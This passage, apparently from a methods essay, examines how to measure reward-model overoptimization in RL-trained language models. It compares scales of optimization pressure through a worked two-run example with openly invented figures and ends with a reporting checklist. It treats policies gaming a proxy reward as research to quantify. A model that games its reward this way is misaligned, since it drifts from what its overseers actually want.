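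The same idea could make proxy gain easier to compare. A team could measure how often the proxy scores the trained policy's response above the initial policy's response to the same prompt. Rescaling the reward model wouldn't change this win rate. But the win rate would become insensitive to further gains as it neared 100%, so the team would also need to compare the trained policy with intermediate checkpoints. Using win rates also wouldn't make two different reward models equivalent, because they could reward different behavior.

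Craftax also shows why comparing models of different sizes at a single dose is risky. A larger model did better than the smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOPs, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon. This let them reuse capacity they already had, while the smaller model benefited from seeing more data for the same compute.

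### Two runs compared on every scale

Run A trains a policy with 1.2 billion parameters for 400 steps, with 512 episodes per step and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Run B trains one with 6 billion parameters for 100 steps, with 2,048 episodes per step and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Both runs use the same reward model and algorithm, make one update per step, and average 500 tokens per episode.

The values of d and proxy gain in the table are invented. Suppose also that gold reward peaked at step 300 in run A and then fell, while in run B it was still rising at step 100. The last column gives the step at which run B reaches the dose that run A had when its gold reward peaked, assuming d and proxy gain grow in proportion to steps.

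| Scale | Run A at step 400 | Run B at step 100 | A to B | Step at which B matches A's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | 400 | 100 | 4:1 | 300 |
| Cumulative learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2:1 | 150 |
| Root-KL distance d (invented) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.5:1 | 113 |
| Proxy gain, in standard deviations (invented) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4:1 | 107 |
| Episodes | 204,800 | 204,800 | 1:1 | 75 |
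| FLOPs | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1:5 | 15 |

Whether run A received more optimization than run B depends on the scale. Run A received more by four of the measures, the same amount by episodes, and less by FLOPs. The scale also affects the evidence that the larger policy, run B, is more resistant to overoptimization. By FLOPs and episodes, run B has passed the point where run A's gold reward peaked, and its own gold reward is still rising, which supports the claim. By the other four measures, run B hasn't reached that point, so the claim has not yet been tested.

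We can still say that run A overoptimized and run B had not by the time it stopped. This claim describes two finished runs, so it doesn't require a common scale.

A longer run B could support a stronger conclusion. If its gold reward were still rising after step 300, it would have lasted longer than run A on every scale. If it had peaked before step 15, it would have overoptimized sooner on every scale. If it peaked between those steps, which run overoptimized sooner would depend on the scale. In that case d deserves the most weight, because the two policies trained against the same reward model with the same algorithm and differ in size by only a factor of five. On the current figures, run B stopped slightly short of the distance at which run A peaked, so another 50 steps would be much more informative than further analysis of the first 100.

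The comparison also can't show why the runs differ, because policy size, batch size and learning rate changed together. A third run could train the smaller policy with run B's batch size and learning rate. It would use a fifth as much compute as run B and separate the effect of policy size from that of the other two settings.

### Choosing a scale for each kind of comparison

If two runs share a recipe and differ only in random seed or stopping point, optimizer steps are enough to compare them. Seed noise is the remaining difficulty, so the team should compare the spread of onsets across several runs.

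If only the learning rate differs, the cumulative learning rate is the best starting point. If only the batch size differs, the team should retune the learning rate and compare by episodes. If clipping, data reuse or staleness differs, KL is the better choice because no simple count corrects for these changes. In all these cases, it helps to plot gold reward against both steps and d. If two curves separate when plotted against steps but coincide when plotted against d, the setting mostly changed how fast the policy moved. If they also separate when plotted against d, the setting probably changed what the policy learned, or how much of its movement was unrelated to reward.

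When comparing policies of different sizes in one family, the team should compare gold reward at matched d, measured as the change from each policy's starting score. It can also report FLOPs to show how much compute each result took. The team should be more cautious when comparing policies from different families, since nothing described here shows that their gold peaks occur at similar KL.

If the optimization method differs, none of the scales reliably measures how much optimization pressure was applied. When both methods use the same reward model, a team can plot gold reward against proxy gain. It can also compare outcomes that need no matching, such as the highest gold reward each method reaches and the gold reward lost by choosing the checkpoint or n with the highest proxy score. When the reward model itself changes, the team should plot gold reward against both d and steps, as the previous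 section explained, and leave out proxy gain unless it has put both models on one scale.

### What to report

Wang and colleagues report 600 steps, 64 prompts per step, 8 responses per prompt and a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. A reader can work out that each run used 307,200 episodes. The cumulative learning rate is 1.2 × 10⁻³ if each step made one update. The second figure depends on a detail that papers often leave out. A complete report would include:

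- the initial policy, its size, the algorithm, the reward model, and every setting that differs between the runs;
- parameter updates, prompts per update and responses per prompt, with separate totals for the episodes and tokens generated and those used for training;
- the learning rate at every update, its cumulative total and the optimizer's settings;
- FLOPs for generation, updates and reward models, with GPU-hours listed separately;
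- KL from a named, fixed reference, per response and per token, with the prompts and sampling temperature used to measure it;
- proxy and gold reward from step 0 onward, with the method used to set their units;
- the clipped fraction, the age of the data, and the number of passes over each batch;
- the onset rule, the interval between tests, the result for every seed, and the number of runs that ended before onset;
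- the number of checkpoints or values of n tried, and the score used to choose among them.
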